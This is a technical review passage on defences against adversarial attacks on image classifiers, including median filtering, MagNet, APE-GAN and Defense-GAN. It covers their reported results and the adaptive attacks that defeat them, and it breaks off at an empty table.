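*A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) tested a median filter on attacked images of bone fractures. The filter restored the original prediction for 98% of the images from a pixel attack, but only 9% of those from DeepFool, which makes small changes across the image. Over all attacks, it restored 35.7%. The researchers applied the filter after the attack, so the attacker could not adapt to it.

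Knowing about the filter may not help an attacker much if they can change only one pixel. The filter's protection comes from its arithmetic rather than from secrecy, so even an attacker who ran the search with the filter in place could move each output value only to a neighbouring one. This changes with more pixels, because an attacker who knows about the filter can place them side by side. The filter also removes fine detail from clean images, which is a serious loss when the whole image is 32 pixels wide.

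Other defences try to repair only the damaged spot. Chen, Xu and Han (2019), in *Patch Selection Denoiser*, clean selected patches of the image with a denoising network. Morshed and colleagues give the method's success rate against one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 as 98.6%. They list 98.7% for a recovery method based on numerical optimisation, and 92% for one that reconstructs the image in three stages. Their summary of defences does not state what the attacker knew in any of these tests, so the figures do not show how well the methods would work against an attacker who used differential evolution on the defended classifier. *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks* compares simpler measures, including smoothing and added noise, on three networks.

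One detector in the review by Morshed and colleagues finds over 99% of one-pixel attacks on MNIST by exhaustively searching each image for the altered pixel, which requires a lot of computation. Su, Vargas and Sakurai objected that detectors of this general kind slow the system down and leave the classifier as easy to fool as before.

A better test lets the attacker query the defended network. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, ran such a test on ImageNet networks that included two vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design. Their defence repairs the network's internal features and leaves the image unchanged. They had noticed that a sparse attack on a CIFAR-10 network changes a few of the final features a great deal and most of them only slightly. A short program, inserted just before the last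 part of the network, overwrites a handful of features with simple expressions. One example sets feature 3 to feature 100 plus 3.267, and feature 121 to a constant. For each image, the defence picks one program at random from a set.

The defence raised accuracy against sparse attacks by 44% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1%. It builds its programs from examples of a given attack and is then tested against that same attack, so a different sparse attack might do better. The attackers could adapt their queries to the defended network's answers, which most tests in this area don't allow, but they had no access to the programs or the weights.

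Results from sparse adversarial training suggest that this worry is justified. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports on two CIFAR-10 networks trained on examples from sparse PGD. They correctly classified 75% to 84% of images when attacked with sparse PGD, but only 35% to 61% when attacked with Sparse-RS, which doesn't use the gradient.

### What a projection would do to one altered pixel

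Defense-GAN projects each incoming image onto its generator's range, which means that it picks the generated image with the smallest total squared error over all pixels. There is a good reason to expect this to remove a one-pixel change. If $x$ is the clean image and $e$ the attacker's change, the error of a generated image $G(z)$ is

$$\|G(z)-(x+e)\|_2^2 = \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 - 2\langle G(z)-x,\,e\rangle + \|e\|_2^2$$

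The first term is what the projection would minimise without an attack. The last term is the same for every $z$, so it doesn't affect the choice. The attacker can influence the choice only through the middle term, which involves just the altered pixel.

If an attacker changes one background pixel of an MNIST digit from 0 to 1, a generated image without this dot has a squared error of 1 at that pixel. A generator that has learned to draw pen strokes probably cannot make an isolated dot, so it would have to draw a small blob instead. If the blob covers 3 by 3 pixels with a brightness of 0.8, the error at the dot falls to 0.04, but each of the eight pixels around it adds 0.64. The total is 5.16, much more than the error from leaving the dot out.

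A rough estimate of the average effect treats the generator's range near a given image as a flat sheet with as many dimensions as the latent code, say 100. When one randomly chosen pixel is changed, projection onto this sheet keeps on average 100/784, or about 13%, of the change's squared length on MNIST, and 100/3,072, or about 3%, for a 32 by 32 colour image. The remaining change is usually spread over many pixels and no longer forms a dot.

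The projection should therefore mostly ignore the pixel, but not entirely. Squared error is more sensitive to outliers than most alternatives, since one value that is off by 1 counts as much as a hundred values that are off by 0.1. With absolute error, it would count only as much as ten. The attacker also does not choose pixels at random. And because a real generator's range is curved, a small change to the input can abruptly change which generated image is nearest. If a sloppy 4 is almost equally close to a generated 4 and a generated 9, one well-placed pixel could make the 9 the nearer of the two, and the classifier would then receive a clean, convincing 9.

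Comparing the image with its reconstruction makes it easy to find the pixel that the projection leaves out, provided the comparison gives large errors enough weight. Morshed and colleagues describe a detector for the tumour slides that uses a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model. It measures the difference with the Minkowski distance, $\big(\sum_i |d_i|^p\big)^{1/p}$, and worked best with $p = 7$. Suppose the reconstruction is off by 0.05 on each of the 12,288 values in a patch, except for one value that the attacker changed, where it is off by 0.8. With $p = 2$ that value contributes about 2% of the sum, and with $p = 7$ practically all of it. The detector found every attack in the test but raised false alarms over harmless flaws in the images.

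The review lists no defence that projects images onto the range of a GAN, so the argument that such a projection would remove a one-pixel change is still a prediction. A fair test would run differential evolution on the defended classifier's probabilities and compute a new projection for each query, up to 40,400 per image.

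## MagNet, APE-GAN and other single-pass defences

Projecting an image onto a generator's range requires a new search for every image. A network trained to repair possibly altered images needs less computation because it processes each image in a single pass. Two well-known defences of this kind, MagNet and APE-GAN, appeared in 2017, and their designers reported that they restored most of the accuracy lost to attacks. However, most of those tests used attacks designed against the classifier without the repair network.

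### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders for its defence. These are networks that learn to reproduce their input, and they do this well only for images like those they were trained on. Meng and Chen trained theirs on ordinary images alone, so that the defence would not depend on any particular attack.

MagNet first runs each image through one or more detectors, which are meant to reject images with large adversarial changes. One type of detector measures the reconstruction error $\|x - ae(x)\|_p$, where $ae(x)$ is an autoencoder's reconstruction of the image $x$. A large error suggests that the image is unlike the training images. The other type compares the classifier's probabilities for the image with those for its reconstruction, because reconstruction tends to change the prediction more for an adversarial image than for an ordinary one. If the image passes every detector,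 an autoencoder called the reformer reconstructs it to remove small adversarial changes, and the classifier labels the reconstruction.

Meng and Chen tested MagNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attacks. Against an attacker who knew the classifier but not MagNet's weights, they reported accuracy above 99% for nine of ten attacks on MNIST and between 76.3% and 100% on CIFAR-10. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

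These figures somewhat overstate how well the defence works. Meng and Chen counted every rejected adversarial image as a correct decision, which is how MagNet could score 100% on CIFAR-10 images altered with FGSM and only 86.8% on unaltered ones. Some of the attacks were also very weak. The FGSM budgets on MNIST were 0.005 and 0.01, far below the customary 0.3, and the undefended classifier still got 96.8% and 91.1% of those images right.

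Meng and Chen conceded that an attacker with full knowledge would win, because MagNet and the classifier together amount to a new classifier with adversarial examples of its own. In their white-box test on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 0.1% or less. They proposed defending instead against a "gray-box" attacker, who knows everything about the defence except its weights. For this purpose they trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random as the reformer. To keep the eight from becoming too similar, they used the loss

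$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, ae_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\Big(ae_i(x), \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} ae_j(x)\Big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first sum rewards accurate reconstructions, and the second rewards each autoencoder for differing from the average of all eight.

Meng and Chen then removed the detectors, because the standard Carlini-Wagner attack could not handle them, and attacked one autoencoder at a time. When MagNet picked its reformer at random from the eight autoencoders, accuracy was about 81%. The attack nearly always worked on the autoencoder it was made for, while the classifier gave the right label about 92.5% of the time with the other seven. Random choice alone therefore accounts for almost exactly the accuracy they measured, since $7/8 \times 92.5\%$ is 81%. The test did not show how MagNet would fare against an attacker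 who targeted all eight autoencoders at once, which Meng and Chen had said a serious attacker would have to do.

### APE-GAN

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, trained the repair network as part of a GAN. (APE stands for "adversarial perturbation elimination".) An ordinary GAN's generator starts from a latent code, but this one starts from an image. Its training data are pairs consisting of a clean image $X$ and a copy $X^{adv}$ altered with FGSM. Apart from a constant, the generator's loss for one pair is

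$$0.7\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(X, G(X^{adv})\big) - 0.3 \log D\big(G(X^{adv})\big)$$

The first term penalises pixel-by-pixel differences between the repaired image and the clean original. The second is small when the discriminator $D$ classifies the repaired image as clean. Shen and colleagues updated the generator twice in each round, because the discriminator otherwise learned too quickly.

They tested APE-GAN on three datasets. The table shows some of the classifiers' error rates, first without APE-GAN and then with it:

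| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% → 1.2% | 9.9% → 10.3% | 22.9% → 24.0% |
| FGSM | 96.3% → 2.8% | 77.8% → 26.4% | 72.9% → 40.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 100% → 1.5% | 100% → 30.5% | 99.7% → 26.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_0$ | 100% → 27.0% | 100% → 46.9% | 100% → 29.4% |

On MNIST, the $L_0$ attacks, which change only some of the pixels, left the highest errors, 27.0% for the one in the table and 38.6% for JSMA. The generator had trained only on FGSM images, in which nearly every pixel changes by the same small amount. On CIFAR-10, the error also rose when the changes were larger than those in training, from 26.4% at the training budget of 0.1 to 63.4% at 0.4.

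Shen and colleagues called these attacks white-box because the attacker knew the classifier, but they computed the adversarial examples on the undefended classifier and only then passed them through the generator. The Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ examples were particularly easy to repair because with $\kappa = 0$ they barely cross the decision boundary, and a slight disturbance can push them back. Shen and colleagues had to store their adversarial images as floating-point numbers because rounding to the usual 256 brightness levels seriously degraded them.

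APE-GAN also lacks the short latent code that made a generator's range attractive as a filter. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, the narrowest layer of its generator holds 6,272 numbers (7 × 7 × 128), which leaves ample room for a perturbation to pass through. MagNet's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 likewise never reduces the image's resolution.

### Attacking the repair network and the classifier together

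Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked both MagNet and APE-GAN in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. For APE-GAN, they reused their earlier $L_2$ attack and changed only the loss, replacing the classifier's logits for the altered image, $Z(x')$, with its logits for the repaired image, $Z(G(x'))$.

MagNet took more work, because they assumed a gray-box attacker who did not know the autoencoders' weights. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and looked for an image that would fool all of them:

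$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \max\big(m_t(R_j(x')),\,-\kappa\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

For an image $u$, $m_t(u)$ is the highest logit among the classes other than the target $t$, minus the logit of $t$. Each $R_j$ is a reformer, each $D_j$ is a detector's score, and $\tau_j$ is the threshold above which that detector rejects the image. The second term falls as the reformed images move towards the target class, and the third is zero once the image passes every detector. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa = 1$ to gain some margin. They also made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so that any image that passed would probably pass the real detectors. They ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent and submitted the result to the real MagNet.

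| Defence | Dataset | Success rate | Mean $L_2$ change without defence | Mean $L_2$ change with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

These were targeted attacks, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. Carlini and Wagner estimated that the defences forced the attacker to make changes about 30% larger, but in their figures the increase ranges from 6% for APE-GAN on MNIST to 67% for APE-GAN on CIFAR-10. Even after the 67% increase, the change is small in absolute terms. Its length is 0.72, which would move each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 3 levels out of 255 if spread evenly.

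In their test, APE-GAN's repair moved the adversarial images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8. The paper doesn't explain why these distances are larger than those in its table. The generator also darkened faint lines that the attack had added to the images.

The attack works because a single-pass repair network is differentiable, like the classifier behind it. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the incoming image is

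$$\nabla_x L\big(F(G(x))\big) = J_G(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L\big(F(u)\big)\Big|_{u = G(x)}$$

where $J_G$ is the matrix of the generator's derivatives. Ordinary training software computes this automatically by working backwards through the classifier and then through the generator, as if they were one longer network. A designer can't easily prevent this, since the repair network needed usable gradients for its own training. Single-pass networks therefore usually lack even the temporary protection of what Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called obfuscated gradients.

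A two-pixel example shows how testing a defence with attacks computed on the bare classifier can mislead. Suppose the classifier's score is $3a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the pixels' brightnesses, and the repair step shrinks any change in $a$ to a tenth while leaving $b$ alone. An attacker who doesn't know about the repair changes $a$ three times as much as $b$. A change of length 1 in this direction lowers the bare classifier's score by 3.16 but the defended score by only 0.60. An attacker who differentiates through both the repair and the classifier finds that the defended score varies as $0.3a + b$. This attacker changes mostly $b$, and a change of length 1 lowers the defended score by 1.04. The repair helps, but much less than the first attack suggests.

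MagNet is also vulnerable to attackers who know nothing about it. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) computed adversarial examples on the undefended network while limiting the $L_1$ norm of the perturbation, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. These examples easily got past MagNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10. MagNet still became a baseline in the tests of Defense-GAN.

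### Better denoisers and harder training

One possible objection is that MagNet and APE-GAN were simply poor at repairing images. Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found that when a denoiser aims only for a small pixel error, the error that remains can grow as it passes through the classifier. They therefore trained their denoiser to make the classifier's later layers, for example its logits, respond to the repaired image as they do to the clean one.

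This improved the repair but did not stop an attack on both networks together. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and reduced accuracy to 0%. Liao and colleagues had acknowledged that their tests assumed an "oblivious" attacker, who is unaware of the defence. Athalye and Carlini replied that security against such an attacker is not useful.

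A more promising response is to train the repair network on attacks that pass through it. In *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2019) applied iterative adversarial training to an autoencoder placed in front of the classifier. They aimed to do the computationally demanding training once and then reuse the autoencoder to protect other classifiers. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes a 2024 method by Lin and colleagues that also combines purification with adversarial training. The method disrupts the perturbation with random transformations and fine-tunes the repair network with an adversarial loss.

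### AutoGAN and the Minimax defence

Two related defences use the GAN's discriminator as the classifier. In *AutoGAN* (Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov, 2018), the generator is an autoencoder, and the discriminator has two labels for each class, one for real images and one for generated ones. To classify an image, the system passes it through the generator, gives the output to the discriminator and adds the two probabilities for each class.

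Lindqvist and colleagues tested AutoGAN only on telling 3s from 7s in MNIST, with FGSM and random noise. In the best case without adversarial training, it classified 89% of the FGSM images correctly, compared with 1% for the baseline. But they gave the attack software only the discriminator, arguing that attackers would have no access to the generator, and did not try an adaptive attack. When they replaced the discriminator with an ordinary classifier trained on the generator's output, accuracy fell to between 1% and 50%, which suggests that the generator did not remove the perturbations by itself.

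In *Minimax Defense against Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Lindqvist and Izmailov (2020) extended the design to all ten MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. They used FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$, they reported accuracies of 98.07% on MNIST, 73.90% on CIFAR-10 and 93.66% on the traffic signs. Ordinary classifiers reached 98.93%, 83.14% and 96.97% on clean images from the same datasets.

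Lindqvist and Izmailov argue that gradient-based attacks should fail because a GAN's minimax game leads the discriminator to solutions that gradient descent cannot reach. This doesn't follow, because an attack uses the finished network's gradient with respect to the pixels, which exists however the weights were found. In any case, they trained their discriminators with standard gradient-based optimisers. They describe no attack that runs through the generator and discriminator together, although they cite Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet and explain that MagNet failed because it consists of neural networks.

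### Using a GAN to train the classifier

GanDef and Rob-GAN use a GAN during adversarial training and then deploy the classifier without an image-repair network, so a white-box attack on the classifier is an attack on the whole defence.

In *GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019), a discriminator predicts from the classifier's logits whether the input was clean or adversarial. The classifier learns to label images correctly while producing logits that reveal as little as possible about which type of input it received. Liu and colleagues tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with white-box FGSM, an iterated FGSM and PGD. Under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 45.62%, compared with 48.33% for plain PGD training, though its accuracy on clean images was two points higher.

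A variant, GanDef-Comb, keeps the discriminator after training and uses it to detect adversarial images. It scored 73.56% in the same PGD test, but its accuracy on clean images fell to 63.97%. Liu and colleagues don't describe an attack on the classifier and discriminator together, so the higher PGD score has the same weakness as MagNet's results.

Liu and Hsieh, in *Rob-GAN*, use the generator to produce extra training images. They noticed that adversarially trained networks are much more robust around their training images than around new ones, and hoped that generated images would reduce this difference. The discriminator is also the classifier, and it trains on real images altered with PGD. A final round of training adds altered generated images.

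They tested it with PGD on CIFAR-10 and on 143 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels. At the largest budget they reported on CIFAR-10, 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1 (about 10/255 on the usual scale), accuracy was 30.25%, compared with 23.58% for ordinary adversarial training. The gain is modest, but the attack had full access to the classifier.

A GAN can also generate the perturbations used in adversarial training. Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud (2023), in *Evaluation of GAN Architectures for Adversarial Robustness of Convolution Classifier*, trained generators to do this, which takes less computation than running PGD in every round. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was about 45% accurate against FGSM and PGD of up to 100 steps, at a budget of 8/255.

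### Repair networks in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on repairing images before classification uses generative models other than GANs. *MANI-Pure* (2025) attributes the decline of GANs in this role to their limited image quality and vulnerability to adaptive attacks. Like APE-GAN, *FlowPure* (2025) maps adversarial images to clean ones, but it uses a continuous normalizing flow, which transforms the image gradually along a learned path. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it beat earlier repair methods against both an attacker unaware of the repair step and a white-box attacker, but it fully preserved accuracy on clean images only in the tests with the unaware attacker.

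Researchers still use GANs in defences. *HQMSGAN* (2026) proposes a hybrid quantum-classical GAN for making classifiers more robust, and cites MagNet's need for a stronger detector and reformer as a reason for new designs. *RemedyGS* (2025) uses a GAN-based repair network against a different threat, images designed to greatly increase the computation needed by software that builds three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The first version of the network produced blurry images, so the researchers added a discriminator. The resulting loss resembles APE-GAN's, with an extra term for perceived similarity.

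*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) cleans training images that an attacker may have poisoned. It uses a GAN as a faster alternative to diffusion models, which can need hundreds of steps per image. To try to remove the poison, it encodes each image with a limited set of learned patterns. The attacker has to poison the images before the classifier is trained and so can't use its outputs to adjust them, but an attacker who knew about the GAN could still design poison to pass through it.

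## Defense-GAN: replacing an image by the nearest one the generator can make

Single-pass repair networks failed because an attacker could compute gradients through them as easily as through the classifier. Defense-GAN instead searches for the latent code whose generated image is closest to each incoming image, and passes only that generated image to the classifier. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) reported that this protected classifiers against both black-box and white-box attacks, and argued that the search would make white-box attacks hard to carry out.

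### The method

The defender first trains a Wasserstein GAN on unaltered images, using the gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues. This training requires no labels and no adversarial examples. When an image $x$ arrives, the defence looks for the code that solves

$$\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

No formula gives the solution, because $G$ is a neural network. The program therefore picks a random code $z_0$ and improves it by gradient descent:

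$$z_{l+1} = z_l - \eta\,\nabla_z \|G(z_l)-x\|_2^2$$

The search adjusts only the code, leaving the generator's weights fixed, and stops after $L$ steps. The resulting image may still be a poor match for $x$, since there may be no downhill path from a code that produces a 9 to one that produces a 4. Defense-GAN therefore runs the search from $R$ random starts, keeps the code $z^*$ whose image is closest to $x$, and passes $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. Most of the experiments used $L = 200$ and $R = 10$, or 2,000 gradient steps per image.

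The projection removes the part of a perturbation that the generator cannot produce and keeps the rest, as a toy generator for two-pixel images shows. Suppose it can only make both pixels equally bright, so that $G(z) = (z, z)$. The closest it can come to the image $(0.7, 0.5)$ is $(0.6, 0.6)$. Starting from $z = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the search moves to 0.24, 0.384 and 0.470, and gradually approaches 0.6. If an attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.1 and darkens the second by 0.1, the classifier's input doesn't change, because the projection of $(0.8, 0.4)$ is still $(0.6, 0.6)$. But if the attacker darkens both pixels by 0.1, the projection keeps the whole change, and the classifier receives $(0.5, 0.5)$.

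The defender can train the classifier on the original images or on their reconstructions. In theory the choice makes no difference, because a good generator reproduces clean images almost exactly. Unless stated otherwise, the results below from Defense-GAN's own experiments are for classifiers trained on reconstructions.

### Why clean images should survive

The defence depends on two claims: the projection leaves clean images nearly unchanged, and it removes adversarial perturbations. Samangouei and colleagues supported the first claim with a theorem and called the second a hypothesis.

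The same three researchers proved the theorem in a paper on recovering images from incomplete measurements, Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*. If $G_t$ is the generator after $t$ rounds of training, then under ideal conditions

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_z \|G_t(z)-x\|_2\Big] = 0$$

The proof starts from the result in "Generative Adversarial Nets" that the distribution of generated images converges to that of real ones. For any image where the generator's probability density is positive, some code produces that image exactly, so the error is zero. The remaining images either belong to a set that can be made arbitrarily small or are very unlikely to occur. Since pixel values are bounded, the error on these images is also bounded, and their contribution to the average error tends to zero.

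The ideal conditions require both networks to have enough capacity to represent the data and the discriminator to reach its optimum in every round, which Kabkab and colleagues conceded might be numerically infeasible. The proof also relies on the generator having a probability density in pixel space. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that a generator's range has zero volume when the latent code is shorter than the image, so such a generator has no density there. The conclusion can still be roughly true if real images lie close to a thin region that the generator covers, but this is an assumption about images that the theorem does not prove.

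On MNIST, at least, the first claim holds up well. With 1,600 steps and ten starts, one classifier got 99.6% of the projected clean digits right, and 99.7% if it had trained on the original images. The results on Fashion-MNIST are less reassuring. With 200 steps, the classifier trained on reconstructions reached 91.5% on clean images and the one trained on originals only 83.7%, so the reconstructions must differ noticeably from the originals. (At 1,600 steps the first figure rises to 96.4%, which is oddly high, because the best classifier in the paper reached only 93.5% on the original images.)

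The theorem does not cover the second claim, because it applies only to images from the training distribution. The triangle inequality gives a weak guarantee. If a clean image lies at distance $r$ from the generator's range and the attacker adds $\delta$, some generated image lies within $r + \|\delta\|$ of the altered image. The generated image nearest to the altered one is therefore at most $r + 2\|\delta\|$ from the clean image. On MNIST, an FGSM perturbation of 0.3 can have an $L_2$ length of 8.4, which makes this bound at least 16.8. Two randomly chosen digits are typically about 10 apart, so the projection could return a different digit and still satisfy the bound.

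Samangouei and colleagues based their hypothesis on the observation that adversarial noise follows a different distribution from the training images. This makes it plausible that the generator can't reproduce most of the noise. But to defeat the defence, an attacker needs only the part that the generator can reproduce, such as a slight change to the shape of a pen stroke.

### Results against black-box attacks

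In the black-box tests, the attacker trained a substitute classifier on 150 images and synthetic ones that the target classifier labelled, then ran FGSM against the substitute with a maximum perturbation of 0.3. Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers, A to D, each with two substitutes, on 9,850 images.

On MNIST, the attack lowered classifier A's accuracy to 63.4% with one of the substitutes, and Defense-GAN raised it to 93.1%. Across all eight pairings of classifier and substitute, accuracy was 88.4% to 93.6% with Defense-GAN and 46.3% to 75.7% with MagNet. On Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN raised accuracy for the same pairing only from 51.3% to 58.6%, and none of the other seven pairings did better.

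Adversarial training with FGSM at the same budget beat Defense-GAN in four of the eight pairings on MNIST and six of the eight on Fashion-MNIST. It had the advantage of training on the attack used in the test. Its accuracy varied much more than Defense-GAN's, ranging from 11.2% to 98.4% on MNIST.

The low figures on Fashion-MNIST are partly due to the budget. At 0.3, even a person has trouble recognising the altered clothes, so a wrong label is not clearly a failure of the defence. With 400 steps, another classifier's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from 88.4% at a budget of 0.1 to 51.3% at 0.3. On MNIST, its accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 93.1%.

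Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *PuVAE*, tested Defense-GAN with 200 steps and 20 starts against FGSM, two variants of it and the Carlini-Wagner attack, all aimed at the classifier alone. Accuracy was 85% to 91% on MNIST, 57% to 69% on Fashion-MNIST and 28% to 38% on CIFAR-10, where the classifiers got more than 80% of the clean images right without the defence. The experiment does not show how much of the CIFAR-10 loss came from the attacks and how much from poor reconstructions, but the defence was of little use there either way. Samangouei and colleagues had made no claim about CIFAR-10.

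### How many steps and how many starts

The number of steps involves a trade-off. This table gives the accuracy of one MNIST classifier with ten starts, on clean images and under black-box FGSM at 0.3:

| Steps ($L$) | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 85.2% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
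| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

Accuracy on clean images keeps rising with more search steps, because a longer search finds a closer match. Accuracy on attacked images peaks near 400 steps and then falls. The search is matching the altered image, and Samangouei and colleagues explain that too many steps make it reproduce some of the adversarial noise. On Fashion-MNIST the peak came at 800 steps, so the best number depends on the data. They acknowledge that this number may also be hard to choose without knowing the attack.

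The theory behind the defence assumes that the projection finds the nearest generated image, but in the experiment a better approximation to that image gave worse protection. Some of the robustness must therefore come from stopping the search before it has fitted the finer details, and not from the limits of what the generator can produce.

Accuracy under attack rose with the number of starts throughout the tested range. With 100 steps, it was 53.3% with one start, 82.0% with five and 94.6% with twenty. Most of the errors with one start had little to do with the attack, because a single search often ends at the wrong digit even when the image is clean. Accuracy on clean images with one start was only 70.4%.

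Extra starts also add little time, because a graphics processor can run them in parallel. With 200 steps, the average running time on one processor was 0.54 seconds with one start and 0.83 seconds with twenty. Extra steps must run one after another, so the time grows in proportion to $L$. Samangouei and colleagues considered these times acceptable for most applications.

Hwang and colleagues developed PuVAE mainly because Defense-GAN was slow. In their tests, Defense-GAN took 14.8 seconds to process a batch of 128 MNIST images, while PuVAE took 0.11 seconds. PuVAE uses a variational autoencoder that also takes a class label as input. It reconstructs each image once for every class and passes the closest reconstruction to the classifier. With a limit of one second, Defense-GAN's accuracy under FGSM fell from 85.3% to 69.3%, while PuVAE's stayed at 81.3%. All of these attacks targeted the classifier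 alone, so the tests don't show which defence would better resist an adaptive attack.

### Detecting attacks by reconstruction error

The distance that the search minimises can also serve as a detector, like the reconstruction error in MagNet. Samangouei and colleagues proposed to flag an image as adversarial if

$$\|G(z^*)-x\|_2^2 > \theta$$

for a chosen threshold $\theta$. They tested this on clean images and their FGSM versions, and it worked well when the search used many steps and starts. A short search leaves a large error on clean images too, which hides the difference.

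Small perturbations were harder to detect without many false alarms. If the generator reproduces none of the perturbation, FGSM adds up to $784\,\epsilon^2$ to the squared error of an MNIST digit. This is 70.6 at $\epsilon = 0.3$ but only 7.8 at $\epsilon = 0.1$, and the error already varies among clean digits.

The detector and the repair also fail on the same perturbations. Any part of a perturbation that the generator can reproduce survives the projection and adds nothing to the reconstruction error. A careful attacker would use this kind of perturbation, but the test used FGSM images made with a substitute classifier, with no constraint keeping them near the generator's range.

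Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, combined the two uses in a procedure called Invert and Classify. It rejects an image if the reconstruction is too far from it, and otherwise classifies the reconstruction. They introduced the procedure only to develop an attack on it, and did not recommend it as a defence.

### White-box attacks and the unrolled loop

In the white-box tests, the attacker knew the classifier, the generator and the random starting codes. Withholding the starting codes made little difference. Samangouei and colleagues used FGSM, a version of FGSM that begins with a small random step, and the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack. Across the four classifiers on MNIST, accuracy was between 91.6% and 98.9% with Defense-GAN and between 2.1% and 19.1% with MagNet. The MagNet results are consistent with its designers' warning about white-box attackers.

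Defense-GAN also tests the defence on CelebA, where the classifiers labelled faces of 64 by 64 pixels as male or female. With 200 steps and only two starts, accuracy was between 90% and 93% under the two forms of FGSM and between 75% and 82% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Without the defence, the classifiers scored about 95% to 97% on clean faces and less than 20% under attack.

Their explanation for these results is that the search loop obstructs the attacker's gradient. The attacker can easily compute how the loss depends on $z^*$, since the generator and classifier together form one ordinary network. But the attacker also needs to know how $z^*$ depends on the image $x$. Write $\mathcal{L}(x,z)$ for $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$. With one start, the first two steps are

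$$z_1 = z_0 - \eta_0 \nabla_z \mathcal{L}(x, z_0)$$

$$z_2 = z_0 - \eta_0 \nabla_z \mathcal{L}(x, z_0) - \eta_1 \nabla_z \mathcal{L}\big(x,\; z_0 - \eta_0 \nabla_z \mathcal{L}(x, z_0)\big)$$

(The paper prints plus signs before the step sizes, which would increase the error if the step sizes are positive.) The image appears twice in the last term, once directly and once through $z_1$. Each further step adds another layer of this kind. Writing out all $L$ steps as one long computation is called unrolling the loop, and the attacker then has to apply the chain rule to every step. For a constant step size, this gives

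$$\frac{\partial z_{l+1}}{\partial x} = \big(I - \eta\,\nabla^2_{zz}\mathcal{L}\big)\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x} - \eta\,\nabla^2_{zx}\mathcal{L}$$

with both second derivatives taken at $(x, z_l)$. Samangouei and colleagues concluded that the calculation becomes "increasingly prohibitive for large L".

In the unrolled calculation for the two-pixel generator, the factor in brackets is 0.6 and the last term adds 0.2. The derivative of the code with respect to either pixel is therefore 0.2 after one step, 0.32 after two, and soon almost exactly 0.5, which is correct because the exact projection is the average of the two pixels.

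A real generator is nonlinear, so the factor is a matrix that changes from step to step. Where this matrix stretches some direction, the error can grow quickly. For example, a factor of 1.1 in each of 200 steps multiplies a quantity by about 190 million. A tiny change to the image can also change which of the $R$ starts is selected, which makes the output jump in a way the gradient does not capture.

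The unrolled gradient is therefore probably unreliable, though it does not take especially long to compute. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and 200 steps were evidently manageable in the paper's tests.

### Why a difficult gradient is not robustness

The results themselves suggest that the white-box attacks failed for lack of a good gradient. This table gives Defense-GAN's accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, once with gradients from a substitute (the one called B) and once with full knowledge:

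| Classifier | MNIST, black-box | MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, black-box | Fashion-MNIST, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
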